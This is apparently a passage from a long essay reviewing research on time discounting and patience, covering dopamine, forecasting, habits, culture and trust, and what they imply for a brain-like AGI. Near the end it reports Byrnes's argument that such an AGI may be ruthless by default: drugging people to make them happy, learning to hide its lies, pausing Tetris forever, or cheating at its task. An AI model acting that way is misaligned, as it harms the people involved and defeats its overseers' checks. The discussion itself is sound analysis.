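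Other mechanisms may make up for differences in dopamine within a normal range but fail beyond it. Patience would then be robust in healthy people and fragile in patients. This fits the finding that pramipexole made mice less patient only if they had a version of Parkinson's disease, and it fits the Parkinson's patients whose choices changed with their agonists. It also fits the wide spread of k among Brown's patients, because a brain that had lost these mechanisms could drift towards either extreme. However, 20 of those 51 patients gave inconsistent answers, so some of the extra spread is surely noise.

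The direction of the correlations is harder to explain, because more dopamine went with less discounting in addiction but with more discounting in Parkinson's disease, obesity and ADHD. An inverted U, in which patience peaks at an intermediate dopamine level, could produce both results if people with addictions were below the peak and the other patients were above it. But Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so its patients should be below the peak unless medication has raised their dopamine past it.

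Many of the samples are also too small to show that patients and controls differ. With 12 gamblers, a correlation of −0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to −0.9, while the interval for the 12 controls is about −0.6 to 0.6. Chance could explain the gap between the two correlations (P ≈ 0.07), and the methamphetamine comparison provides almost no evidence of a difference. The gap for dopamine release is much too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from the same 24 people.

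Selection could create the contrast even if healthy people had no special protection. The 144 healthy adults had no history of psychiatric illness or substance abuse, did not smoke and had taken stimulants at most twice. Screening like this removes many of the people with the most unusual dopamine systems or the steepest discounting, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the correlation in the striatum was 0.03 among the 109 adults scanned there, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.2.

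The severity of addiction could also explain the correlation between D2 receptors and discounting. Years of heavy drug use may reduce D2 receptors and also leave a person poor, unwell and unsure of the future. The most severely addicted people would then have the fewest receptors and the steepest discounting, even if the receptors had no effect on patience. Medication could create similar correlations in other groups.

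The idea that buffers fail outside a normal range is plausible, and the experiments that tested patients and mice both on and off a drug support it better than the scans do. To test it properly, researchers could give a placebo and several doses of the same agonist to healthy adults and to Parkinson's patients who had never taken an agonist. If the idea is right, discounting should barely change across the lower doses in healthy people but should change at those doses in the patients. If differences in medication or life history explain the existing results, the two groups should respond alike.

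## Experiments on planning and imagining the future

If something in healthy brains makes up for differences in dopamine, planning is an obvious candidate. A person who can work out what $100 will be worth to them next month has a reason to wait for it. Some researchers argue that patience is largely a matter of representing later outcomes well, so the brain needs no stored discount rate. Changing how people think about the future makes them more patient, often more than drugs do. But people who plan more aren't reliably more patient, and some people who can't imagine their own future still discount money normally.

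### Do planners wait longer?

A "model-free" learner stores a value for each action and repeats whatever has been rewarded, while a "model-based" learner has learned what each action leads to and works out the consequences when it chooses.

Psychologists distinguish model-free learning from planning with a two-step task. In one version, a person picks one of two spaceships. The first flies to a red planet 70% of the time and to a purple planet otherwise, and the second does the reverse. On each planet the person picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the first spaceship flies to the purple planet and the person finds treasure there. A model-free learner will choose the first spaceship again, because that choice led to treasure. A planner will switch to the second, because it flies to the purple planet more often.

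In one experiment, 32 young adults did this task and also made 102 choices between an immediate sum and a larger one up to 180 days later. Those who planned more chose the later reward more often (r = 0.38), but planning had almost no correlation with the discount rate k (r = −0.07). To explain the mismatch, the researchers used response times from these people and 462 others to split patience into two parts. One was a bias for or against waiting that a person had before seeing the offer, such as a rule never to wait more than ten days. The other was how quickly a person built up evidence for the better option. Only the second part correlated with planning (r = 0.33), and with 32 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.6.

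Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017), in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*, ran a larger test, giving 168 people a two-step task and a set of hypothetical choices about money. None of their 24 analyses gave any evidence that planners discount less. A sample this large would very probably have revealed a true correlation of 0.3, though noise in the two-step task could hide a weaker one. Some participants did the two tasks almost two years apart, but the 51 who did both on the same day showed no link either.

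Solway and colleagues point out that a good planner needn't be patient. Someone who forecasts the future accurately may see that it is bleak or uncertain, and sensibly take the money now. People may also not simulate the future when answering questions about money unless someone prompts them to. Either way, the evidence that natural planners are more patient is weak.

### Discounting from noisy forecasts

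Planning could still determine patience through the accuracy of a person's forecasts. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes a person who cares equally about every date but can't perfectly foresee how good a future reward will be. When this person imagines the reward, their forecast contains random error whose variance grows in proportion to the delay.

A sensible forecaster doesn't take a noisy forecast at face value. They combine it with a prior, meaning what they know about how good rewards of that kind usually are. Let U be the variance of such rewards around their average, and W the variance of the error that each day of delay adds. After t days, the error has variance Wt. The best estimate weights each source of information by 1 divided by its variance, so the weight on the forecast is

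(1/Wt) / (1/Wt + 1/U) = U / (U + Wt) = 1 / (1 + (W/U)t)

If rewards of this kind are worth nothing on average, the person's average estimate is the true value multiplied by this weight. This is Mazur's hyperbolic curve with k = W/U. With W/U = 0.01 per day, a concert worth 10 seems worth about 5 from 100 days away, because the forecast and the prior get equal weight at that delay. A researcher who fitted a discount curve to this person's choices would find k = 0.01, even though the person has no discount rate.

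The half-value delay is U/W, so cutting the noise variance tenfold lengthens it tenfold, from 100 days to 1,000. Imagining the event ten times and averaging the results cuts the variance this much only if the ten forecasts have independent errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for averaging several mechanisms gives a variance 0.55 times as large, and the half-value delay grows only 1.8-fold.

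Patience therefore responds in proportion to forecasting noise, without the extreme sensitivity that a gain close to 1 would produce. But the time horizon can still be fragile if the noise normally varies several-fold, and people plausibly differ that much in how well they foresee next year.

The model also implies that the same person will discount more or less steeply depending on how well they understand the choice. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden (2015) in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a task with similar timing that resembled foraging. In another experiment they cite, people who had an extra hour to think chose more patiently when dividing work between the present and a later date.

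If rewards are worth something on average, forecasts of distant events should drift towards that average instead of towards zero. For example, with an average of 1 and W/U of 0.1 per day, an event worth 0.5 seems worth 0.75 when it is ten days away, so postponing it makes it look better. An event worth −1 seems neutral at the same distance. A poor forecaster can therefore overlook a distant harm as easily as a distant reward.

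None of this shows that noise causes most human discounting. An unfamiliar task could reduce patience in other ways, for example by making an animal doubt that the reward will come. Gabaix and Laibson accept that people may also have ordinary time preferences, with poor foresight adding to their apparent impatience.

### The same mistakes without any waiting

People discount steeply over short delays and much less steeply over long ones. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested whether this pattern has anything to do with time by asking 500 people to value both delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and "atemporal mirrors" of them. In the mirror of that payment, the $50 shrinks by 4% twelve times and the person can receive the remainder immediately. The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, however patient the person is.

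People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. Enke and colleagues converted the answers into yearly discount rates, which fell 86% as steeply with the number of times a payment shrank as they did with real delays. A person's errors in valuing the shrinking payments also predicted their answers about delayed money (r = 0.34).

No one has to wait in the mirror task, so a mixture of discount rates can't explain the pattern there. This is a problem for the idea that human discounting is hyperbolic because the brain mixes neurons with different discount factors, and for Gabaix and Laibson's account, in which noise comes from looking further into the future. Enke and colleagues think people find it hard to combine an amount with a delay, and fall back on answers that vary too little with the length of the delay.

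Two other results support them. In a separate group of 645 people, yearly discount rates fell as the delay grew, but the fall was a tenth as large in confident, consistent answers as in the rest. Enke and colleagues also gave 302 people harder versions of the questions. They wrote $40 as (4 × 8 / 2) + (8 × 9 / 2) − 12, or disguised the dates in a similar way, and set a 25-second time limit. These people were more impatient over short delays than people who saw the plain versions.

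The mirrors explain the shape of the discounting curve better than they explain how patient people are overall. Enke and colleagues chose the 4% shrinkage to match the monthly discounting they saw with real delays, so the similar average values in the two tasks don't show that impatience is a mistake. Even confident people discounted. Unsure people were less patient than others over short delays but more patient over long ones, so confusion didn't push everyone towards impatience. Unsure people would rank as impatient on a questionnaire about the next month but might rank as patient on one about the next seven years.

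### Imagining a future event

Psychologists can also try to improve people's view of the future directly. In "episodic future thinking", a person vividly imagines a specific event, such as a friend's wedding in three months, and then chooses between money now and more money around that time. *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, 2021) combined 174 estimates from 48 articles and found that the technique made people's choices more far-sighted by 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55).

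Under the conversion used for the drug trials, this effect makes the half-value delay about 1.8 times as long with the fourfold spread in k, and 2.5 times as long with the eightfold spread. The effect is more than five times the average effect of raising dopamine and somewhat larger than the uncertain estimate for serotonin. Publication bias probably doesn't explain it, because Rösch and colleagues included many unpublished experiments and the effect remained after further corrections.

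The effect was stronger when the imagined event was vivid and related to the delayed choice, as one would expect if imagining improves forecasts. It was also stronger for positive events, which is harder to interpret. A clearer view of a good event should make waiting more attractive, but a pleasant thought might also just improve people's mood or lead them to guess the answer the experimenter wants.

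Vivid imagery alone doesn't seem to be enough to reduce discounting. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) asked people to recall events from their past, which probably uses many of the same mental processes as imagining the future, but this did not reliably reduce discounting across three experiments. Imagining the future may not help with every kind of choice either. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) reports no significant effect on how people valued earlier and later years of life.

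These experiments usually measure patience while people are thinking about the event or soon afterwards, so the effect may fade once they stop. Some evidence suggests that better information can have lasting effects. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which older American workers learned how much their state pension would grow if they retired later. This raised the share who worked over the following year by four percentage points. But these workers had learned a useful fact, which is easier to retain than a vivid mental picture.

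### Dates instead of delays

Even a small change in wording affects k. In *Association of temporal discounting with transdiagnostic symptom dimensions*, Keidel, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave 731 American adults the Monetary Choice Questionnaire twice in one session, with hypothetical money. One version gave the delay before a payment, such as "in 19 days", and the other gave the date, such as November 30. The amounts and delays were the same in both versions, and the order was random.

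People discounted less steeply when they saw dates instead of delays, by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.29). The half-value delay, calculated from the average logarithm of k, was 181 days with dates and 118 days with delays. Reward size had a larger effect. The half-value delay was about 74 days for later rewards of $25 to $35 and about 198 days for those of $75 to $85.

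Keidel and colleagues suggest that a date makes people think of a specific occasion and makes the wait seem shorter. A simpler possibility is that people who see two dates don't work out how many days separate them, so they give the delay less weight. *Search predicts and changes patience* supports the general idea that how people compare options affects their patience.

In that 2017 paper, prompting people to compare amount with amount and delay with delay substantially reduced discounting, although most of them said the prompt hadn't changed their behaviour.

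A parameter like γ is unlikely to change between two versions of a question, so these shifts confirm that k is not a fixed setting. But k also reflects something stable about each person. Keidel and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.9 between participants' k with delays and their k with dates, so the wording left their ranking much the same, although estimating both in one statistical model may have inflated the correlation. The spread of the changes suggests that roughly a quarter of participants discounted more steeply with dates than with delays.

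Unsure people may be especially easy to persuade. Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

### Patience without imagination

If patience depended on imagining the future, people who lost that ability should become impatient. The hippocampus supports memories of personal events, and people with damage to it often can't imagine future events in detail either. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, tested K.C., a man with amnesia who could not imagine future experiences. His discounting of delayed rewards was still orderly and within the range of healthy people. Later studies of small groups with amnesia also found normal discounting of hypothetical money.

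K.C. may have relied on general knowledge instead, such as the fact that he would still need money next month. This would be an example of buffering. In a later experiment, considering general facts about the future made people with amnesia more patient, provided the facts appeared next to the choices.

But the result has other explanations. The healthy range is so wide that K.C. could have become several times less patient after his amnesia began and still looked normal. He might also have been repeating preferences he formed before the damage. Or healthy people may not imagine the future when they answer these questions, in which case K.C. had lost nothing the task required.

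Prompts to imagine the future can help test that last explanation. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes a study in which healthy people became more patient when they imagined spending a future reward, but people with amnesia did not. If so, people can be patient without imagining the future, but imagining it makes them more patient. However, other researchers found that most of their amnesic patients responded to cues about future events, perhaps because the cues supplied useful facts as well as prompting mental images.

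The effect of hippocampal damage also depends on the type of task. The damage affected people's discounting when they had to wait in real time for real rewards, but not when they answered hypothetical questions. Rats with hippocampal damage choose impulsively too, and rats always have to sit through the delay. General knowledge may be enough to answer a questionnaire patiently but not to get through an actual wait.

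Poor imagination and steep discounting do occur together in some conditions. *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of both in Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues, 2021) attributes both to damage to that region. These conditions disrupt much more than imagination, so they are weaker evidence about its role than amnesia is.

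### When planning protects patience and when it doesn't

Forecasting noise can dilute a change in a true discount rate. Suppose a person discounts exponentially at 0.005 per day and also has noisy forecasts, with W/U = 0.005 per day. If the average reward is worth nothing, a reward t days away keeps a share of its value equal to

e^(−0.005t) / (1 + 0.005t)

which falls to one half after about 75 days. The table shows how this half-value delay responds to tenfold changes in the discount rate and the noise.

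| Discount rate per day | Forecasting noise (W/U) per day | Half-value delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 75 days |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 168 days |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 13 days |
| 0.005 | 0.0005 | 126 days |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 750 days |

Cutting the discount rate tenfold only a little more than doubles the half-value delay, because the person still can't see far enough ahead to value distant rewards fully. Raising the rate tenfold has a much larger effect, cutting the delay to a sixth, because a person who barely cares about next month gains little from foreseeing it.

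When forecasting noise is ten times lower, the same tenfold cut in the discount rate lengthens the half-value delay sixfold, from 126 days to 750. A brain-like AGI that learned to forecast well could therefore become more sensitive to an error in its discount rate.

People can also use planning to compensate for impatience, for example by locking their savings away before they are tempted to spend them, but they have to recognise the problem first. The person in Gabaix and Laibson's model changes their mind as a reward gets closer, much as an impulsive person does, but never wants to restrict their future choices, because each new decision seems to rest on better information than the last.

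## Habits, learned norms and trust

People can also act patiently without thinking about the future. They may have a habit of waiting, follow a rule against taking the early reward, or have arranged things so that they never see it. None of these involves weighing the present against the future at the moment of choice, so each might keep behaviour steady even if the person's discount rate changed. Habits and customs seem to affect how long children wait, but mainly in the situations where the children learned them.

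### Patience without weighing the future

Someone who has put $50 into savings every payday for years may do it without considering what else the money could buy. Psychologists call this a habit, a learned link between a situation and an action. Norms can rule out an option altogether. At a dinner where nobody eats until everyone has food, a hungry guest doesn't compare eating now with eating in five minutes, because they don't consider eating now. People can also remove the temptation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Control May Lie at the Heart of Student Success*, the psychologist Angela Duckworth favours tactics such as leaving one's phone in another room while studying.

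People with good self-control may rely on habits more than on willpower. Galla and Duckworth (2015), in *More than Resisting Temptation*, point to evidence that such people hold back impulses less often in daily life than others do. In six studies of 2,274 people, they found that good habits statistically accounted for part of the link between self-control and success. For example, teenagers with better self-control before a five-day meditation retreat had stronger meditation habits three months later, and those habits helped explain who met their practice goals. But the evidence is correlational, so something else, such as a quiet home, could produce both the habits and the success.

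A habit of waiting could partly protect a person's patience from a change in their brain. Suppose a person waits out of habit on 75% of occasions and weighs the options on the other 25%, choosing to wait in 60% of those cases. Overall, they wait 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 90% of the time. If a change in their brain cuts the 60% to 20%, the overall figure falls only to 80%. In an unfamiliar situation where no habit applies, they weigh the options every time, so the same change cuts how often they wait from 60% to 20%.

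### Food in Japan, gifts in the United States

If patience came mainly from a general discount rate, people who wait longer for one kind of reward should also wait longer for others. *Cultures Crossing* (Yanaoka, Michaelson and Guild, 2022) tested 80 Japanese and 58 American children, aged four and five, to see whether local custom matters more. Japanese children usually wait to eat until everyone has food, at home and at school. American children often have to wait to open presents, for example until the end of a birthday party, while Japanese children more often open them immediately.

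In a marshmallow test, each child could earn a second treat by waiting 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned children to receive either marshmallows or small wrapped gifts as treats. Parents rated their child's inhibitory control, the ability to plan and hold back inappropriate responses. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means children with more inhibitory control were less likely to give in at any given moment.

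| Children and reward | Local custom of waiting | Median wait | Hazard ratio for inhibitory control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, food | Yes | 15.0 min | 0.81 (0.44–1.51) |
| Japan, gift | No | 4.6 min | 0.56 (0.38–0.82) |
| United States, gift | Yes | 14.5 min | 0.89 (0.54–1.46) |
| United States, food | No | 3.7 min | 0.63 (0.37–1.11) |

Yanaoka and colleagues found that Japanese children waited about three times as long for food as for gifts, while American children waited about four times as long for gifts as for food. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.002), and the researchers had preregistered their prediction.

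A single discount rate for each country can't produce a reversal, because if Japanese children discounted less steeply, they would have waited longer for both rewards. The median waits for the two rewards average about 10 minutes in Japan and 9 in the United States, so a comparison of those averages would have shown almost no difference between the countries.

Children could have separate discount rates for food and gifts, but that alone wouldn't explain why the rates differ in opposite directions in the two countries. American children said they liked opening gifts more than eating marshmallows, which might explain part of the American result. Japanese children showed no clear preference, so liking one reward more can't easily explain the Japanese result.

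Parents' reports also suggest that habit matters. Japanese children with stronger habits of waiting to eat waited longer for food (r = 0.57), but the correlation between these habits and waiting for gifts was weak and not significant (r = 0.20). Neither correlation was significant among American children. The researchers didn't measure habits of waiting to open gifts, so the evidence that habit matters is weaker for the American children.

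The results for inhibitory control are the most direct evidence on buffering. If custom makes waiting automatic, weak inhibitory control should matter less where the custom applies. In both countries, the hazard ratio was closer to 1 for the customary reward. But this pattern could easily be chance (P = 0.18), and any effect of inhibitory control is harder to detect when few children give in.

### Customs in Cameroon, Germany and China

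In *Waiting for the Second Treat* (2018), the psychologist Bettina Lamm and colleagues compared 76 four-year-olds from Nso farming families in Cameroon with 125 middle-class German children. Science News' *African farmers' kids conquer the marshmallow test* reports that 53 of the Nso children, or 70%, waited the full ten minutes for a second puff-puff, a small local pastry. About 30% of the German children waited that long, according to KQED's *Want to teach your kids self control*. The German children also whined, cried and squirmed more.

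Lamm's team found that children's waiting was related to their mothers' goals for them and ways of interacting with them. But the study used only food as the reward, so it can't distinguish a custom about food from a general difference in patience. The groups also differed in wealth and in many other ways besides upbringing. Still, the Nso children's calmer behaviour is what one would expect if they were following a habit and had less of an impulse to resist.

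Some norms may apply in more situations than a custom about meals does. *Waiting for the better reward* describes how Chinese parents and schools deliberately teach self-restraint and reports that Chinese children tend to do better than Western children on tests of self-control. A child who practises waiting in many settings might be more likely to wait in a new one, as Yanaoka and colleagues also suggest.

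### Teaching patience

Animals can learn to wait through gradual practice. In 1978, James Mazur and Alexandra Logue gave pigeons a choice between a small and a large helping of grain, both delayed by six seconds. Over more than 11,000 trials, they shortened the delay before the small helping until it came immediately. The four trained birds chose the large, delayed helping more often than untrained birds, which almost never chose it. But when Mazur and Logue swapped the keys that delivered the two helpings, only two of the four still preferred the large one. The other two may have learned to peck a particular key rather than to wait.

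Gradual practice can work in people too. In 1988, Schweitzer and Sulzer-Azaroff used it with a small group of impulsive preschool children, most of whom became more willing to wait. Children can also form habits of self-control in the laboratory. The review *Adaptive habits* describes five-year-olds who began preparing in advance for a task when reacting at the last moment worked badly, and kept doing so afterwards.

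Better evidence that people can learn patience comes from *Fostering Patience in the Classroom* (Alan and Ertac, 2017), a randomized study of a school programme in Istanbul. It assigned 37 state primary schools to lessons in spring 2013, lessons that autumn, or a control group. Teachers were to spend at least two hours a week for up to eight weeks on stories and games about the future. In one story, a girl who wants a bicycle uses a time machine to see what happens if she saves and if she doesn't. Teachers were told in training not to push children to wait, because waiting isn't right for everyone in all circumstances.

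Alan and Ertac then offered the children real choices, such as two small gifts today or a larger number in a week. Soon after the lessons, taught children were willing to wait a week for about 0.8 fewer extra gifts than controls, an effect of 0.27 to 0.29 standard deviations. In a later test, children divided five tokens between an earlier and a later date, and tokens saved for the later date bought more. Eight months after their lessons, the first group taught allocated about 23% fewer tokens to the earlier date than controls did. The effect remained some months later, when children made their choices anonymously.

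Nearly three years after the first lessons, when the children had moved to new schools with new teachers, the effect was 0.16 to 0.23 standard deviations for choices involving a two-week wait. Under the conversion used for the drug trials, the early effect would multiply the half-value delay by about 1.5 to 1.8, and the later effect would multiply it by about 1.2 to 1.6. The early effect is more than three times as large as the average effect of raising dopamine.

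The long-term result is less secure than the early one. Alan and Ertac could trace only 63% of the children, although taught and untaught children dropped out at similar rates. The effect lasted mainly among pupils who had been academically stronger at the start, and the children's own reports of their self-control showed no effect.

The lessons may have changed behaviour outside the tests too. About 23% of untaught children got a low grade for behaviour, and taught children were about 10 percentage points less likely to get one. The same teachers gave the lessons and the grades, so they might have become more lenient in their grading. However, the effect was no different for teachers who were more senior or had known the children longer, whose grading the programme should have influenced less.

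The lessons may have helped the children picture the future better, or led them to see themselves as patient people. Alan and Ertac don't claim that the lessons changed discount rates. In *Does a Forward-Looking Perspective Affect Self-Control and the Demand for Commitment?*, Alan, Ertac and Gumus (2020) found that children who had taken the lessons planned to eat less chocolate on the earlier of two dates, and then ate even less than they had planned. This looks more like following a personal rule than weighing the options again, which would more often tempt a child to eat more than planned.

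Another randomized programme taught first graders to picture a goal, think about what might get in the way and make an if-then plan for dealing with it. It improved their impulse control and led to lasting gains in academic skills, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is it worthwhile to teach self-regulation?* (2022). An if-then plan is a deliberate way to build a habit, since it ties an action to a situation in advance.

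Lessons about the future may carry over to other situations more widely than customs do. The lessons affected choices about toys and chocolate, and apparently behaviour in class, whereas Japanese children's habit of waiting for food did little to make them more patient with gifts.

### Trust that the reward will come

Waiting makes sense only if the reward is likely to arrive. Before a marshmallow test, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, gave 28 children aged three to five evidence of whether a researcher kept her promises. She twice promised to fetch something better for an art project, first new art supplies and then nicer stickers. She brought them for half the children, but came back to the others and apologised that there weren't any.

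Children whose researcher had kept her promises waited 12 minutes on average before eating the marshmallow, compared with 3 minutes for children whose researcher had not. Nine of the 14 children in the first group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 in the second. The two groups showed no clear difference in mood. Kidd and colleagues accept that self-control matters too, and five children in the first group ate the marshmallow early.

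The true effect is probably smaller than the original experiment found. Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, adapted the experiment for 75 children. After the researcher kept her promises, 72% waited the full 15 minutes, compared with 40% after she came back without the supplies. When she openly kept the best supplies for herself and brought the child others, 28% waited. The news site Silicon Canals describes a 2020 experiment with 60 children that also found a smaller effect. *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* reports that five- and six-year-olds waited longer when the child they were partnered with promised to wait than when that child sounded unsure.

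A child who doesn't discount at all should still eat the marshmallow right away if they think the researcher probably won't bring a second. Waiting offers a chance p of two marshmallows, which is worth 2p on average, so it beats taking one now only if p is above 50%. Kidd and colleagues give the example of a child in a crowded shelter, where older children often steal treats. Eating immediately would be sensible for that child, but not for one whose parents keep their promises.

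Doubt about whether a payment will arrive can also produce exactly the same choices as discounting. Suppose someone values future money as much as present money but thinks the payment might fall through, and is unsure how large the daily risk is. If they consider higher risks progressively less likely, with the same exponential distribution as in the earlier derivation for neurons, their valuations follow Mazur's hyperbolic curve, with k equal to the average daily risk. If that average is 1%, a questionnaire would give them a k of 0.01, entirely because of doubt.

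Trust can therefore also change patience several-fold while a parameter like γ stays fixed. Trust doesn't make patience more robust in general. A child who waited regardless of what the researcher had done before would be more consistently patient, but would often lose out.

### Differences between countries

Countries can differ in how sensible it is to wait. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices scaled to local incomes. Americans, for example, first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Scores ran from 0, for people who always chose to receive money later and pay sooner, to 19, for people who always did the opposite. National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina.

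People tended to discount more steeply in countries with more inequality or very high inflation. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 next year buys only what $367 buys today. Even the most generous offer in the study, $750 in a year, would then buy only what $500 buys today, so someone who always took the immediate money could be perfectly patient.

But inflation should also make people want to postpone payments, because they can pay later with money that is worth less. In countries with extreme inflation, Ruggeri and colleagues found extreme preferences only for money people would receive. General insecurity about the future may therefore have mattered as well as the falling value of money.

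People in poorer countries also tended to discount more steeply. Yet the Nso children waited longer than middle-class German children, another sign that a group's patience with food can differ from its patience with money.

At most 20% of the variation in scores was between countries. National customs and economic conditions therefore can't explain most of the differences between people, at least in choices about money. They could still have large effects in particular situations, because combining many choices into one score can hide such effects. Averaging the results for food and gifts would have done this in Yanaoka's experiment.

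### Do habits and norms buffer changes in the brain?

To show that a habit buffers patience, researchers would have to change something in the brain, such as dopamine signalling, and find that people waited about as long as before where the habit applied but not elsewhere. These experiments on habits, norms and trust changed or compared rewards, lessons, promises and cultures, but none altered the children's brain chemistry. The case for buffering by habits is therefore an inference from how habits work.

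Parkinson's patients on dopamine agonists provide a closer test of whether habits and norms protect people against a strong drug. Most had presumably spent decades forming ordinary spending habits and living among people who disapprove of reckless gambling. Yet about half of those who took agonists in Corvol's study developed an impulse control disorder within five years, so habits and norms can't give complete protection. They may give some, but the study didn't compare patients with stronger and weaker habits.

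A change in the brain could also weaken the habit of waiting. Habits depend partly on the dorsolateral striatum, which receives a lot of dopamine, so a drug that steepened discounting might disrupt the habit too. Norms depend on caring what other people think, which drugs and illness can also alter. The drug or illness would then be a global change, which buffering protects against poorly.

Any protection that habits provide might also be temporary. A person's habits might persist for a while after their discount rate changes, then shift with new experience, as a temporal-difference learner's stored values do after a change in γ. Norms could last longer, because other people keep enforcing them.

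Researchers could test this in healthy adults by training them for several weeks to wait for one kind of reward but not for another, then lowering their serotonin by tryptophan depletion on one day and giving them a placebo on another. Depletion seems to make people less patient, which suits this test because volunteers who already wait almost every time have little room to become more patient. If the habit is a buffer, depletion should reduce waiting for the untrained reward more than for the trained one.

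## What the human evidence implies for a brain-like AGI

A brain-like AGI might plan better than people and have weaker habits, or it might lack the norms that help people wait. It might also pursue goals that are years away without a high discount factor γ, because people's long-term goals may not come from γ either.

### How a distant goal can be rewarding now

Byrnes thinks the brain has an adjustable parameter related to time discounting, though it works somewhat differently from γ in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes proposes that the brain favours whichever thought is most rewarding at the moment, rather than adding up discounted future rewards. On this view, we can predict whether Carol will take cocaine by asking whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it comes to mind, not whether the drug will bring her more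 reward later.

A thought can include a goal, as when someone thinks of going to the gym to get fit. Suppose the exercise makes this thought 3 points less attractive and getting fit makes it 5 points more attractive. The total is +2, so the person goes to the gym unless a better thought comes along. The sum has no discount factor, so it is the same whether getting fit takes six weeks or six months, unless the longer delay makes the goal itself less attractive.

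Byrnes uses a slice of cake to explain how goals become attractive. Eating the cake is pleasant, and the brain attaches some of that pleasure to the idea of eating such a cake, which makes later thoughts involving that idea attractive too. Idly thinking about the cake is slightly attractive, having a workable plan to get some is more attractive, and deciding to carry out the plan is more attractive still. Temporal-difference learning could produce this gradient, because people tend to daydream just before they plan and plan just before they decide.

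Suppose eating the cake is worth 10 and each earlier stage keeps 90% of the value of the next. Deciding to get the cake is then worth 9, planning is worth 8.1 and daydreaming is worth about 7.3. The number of stages is the same whether the cake is for tonight or for a birthday next month, so discounting at each stage instead of each second can support a plan that takes a month. Mohebi and colleagues make a similar suggestion about changes of situation.

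In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years. An ordinary learning agent would need a discount factor (γ) extremely close to 1 to plan that far ahead. Byrnes calls the discount factor "clearly irrelevant" in this case because the student has never been a doctor and so can't have learned from experience how rewarding it is.

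That goes a little too far. People do discount, so something must make distant goals less attractive. In the gym example, the person keeps going as long as the goal retains more than 60% of its attraction. If attraction follows Mazur's hyperbolic curve with k = 0.01 per day, the plan fails for goals more than 67 days away. Halving k doubles that limit to 133 days. So Byrnes's account avoids the extreme sensitivity of a γ close to 1, but the horizon can still change in inverse proportion to a discount rate.

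### Pride in being patient

Byrnes thinks that people's long-term plans nearly always depend on an immediate social reward. He proposes that humans have an innate drive, Approval Reward, that makes it pleasant to have other people's approval or even imagine it. Someone who is saving for a car feels proud of saving today and perhaps tells friends how it's going. That pride is immediate, so they aren't simply giving up pleasure now for pleasure later.

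As evidence, Byrnes describes how people react to long-term plans that don't seem to earn approval. When someone takes a better-paid job to give more to charity, people often assume that they really want the money or status. Byrnes suggests that the practice has become more common because a community now admires it.

Pride probably helps people save, but it can't explain all patience. Pigeons and rats can wait for larger rewards, presumably without pride, though only for seconds. Byrnes's claim is also hard to test because imagined approval counts, so even the schoolchildren in Istanbul who chose anonymously could have been proud of waiting.

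A brain-like AGI would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that. Without it, the AGI would lack one source of human patience. But it wouldn't necessarily be short-sighted, because it could still find a thought attractive because of the goal in it. Byrnes expects such a system to choose actions mainly for their effects on the future, whether or not anyone would approve of the steps.

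### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In 2026, Byrnes argued that a brain-like AGI would be ruthless by default. If an AI can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new field of science, something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes sees only two practical explanations. The AI could imitate skilled humans, as Byrnes thinks language models mostly do. Or it could want certain things to happen and search for actions that bring them about, as a brain-like AGI would.

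A search like this considers any action that serves the goal. If the goal is for a person to be happy, drugging them by force might score well. Programmers can punish only the lies they detect, so the AI may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. In one small, real example, a program paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

This argument doesn't depend on γ. The long horizon comes from the job, since an AI that runs a company for years has to choose some actions for their effects years later. But an AI can be ruthless without being far-sighted. A chess program will sacrifice any amount of material to win the game, but nothing that happens after the game affects its choices. Similarly, a ruthless AI with a one-hour horizon might cheat at its task, but it would have little reason to gather resources for next year.

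Byrnes doesn't think ruthlessness is inevitable. A capable AI could also care about how it acts, as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend does. Evolution gave humans social instincts that produce such wishes, and programmers might learn to build something similar into an AI.

### Shard theory and reliable values

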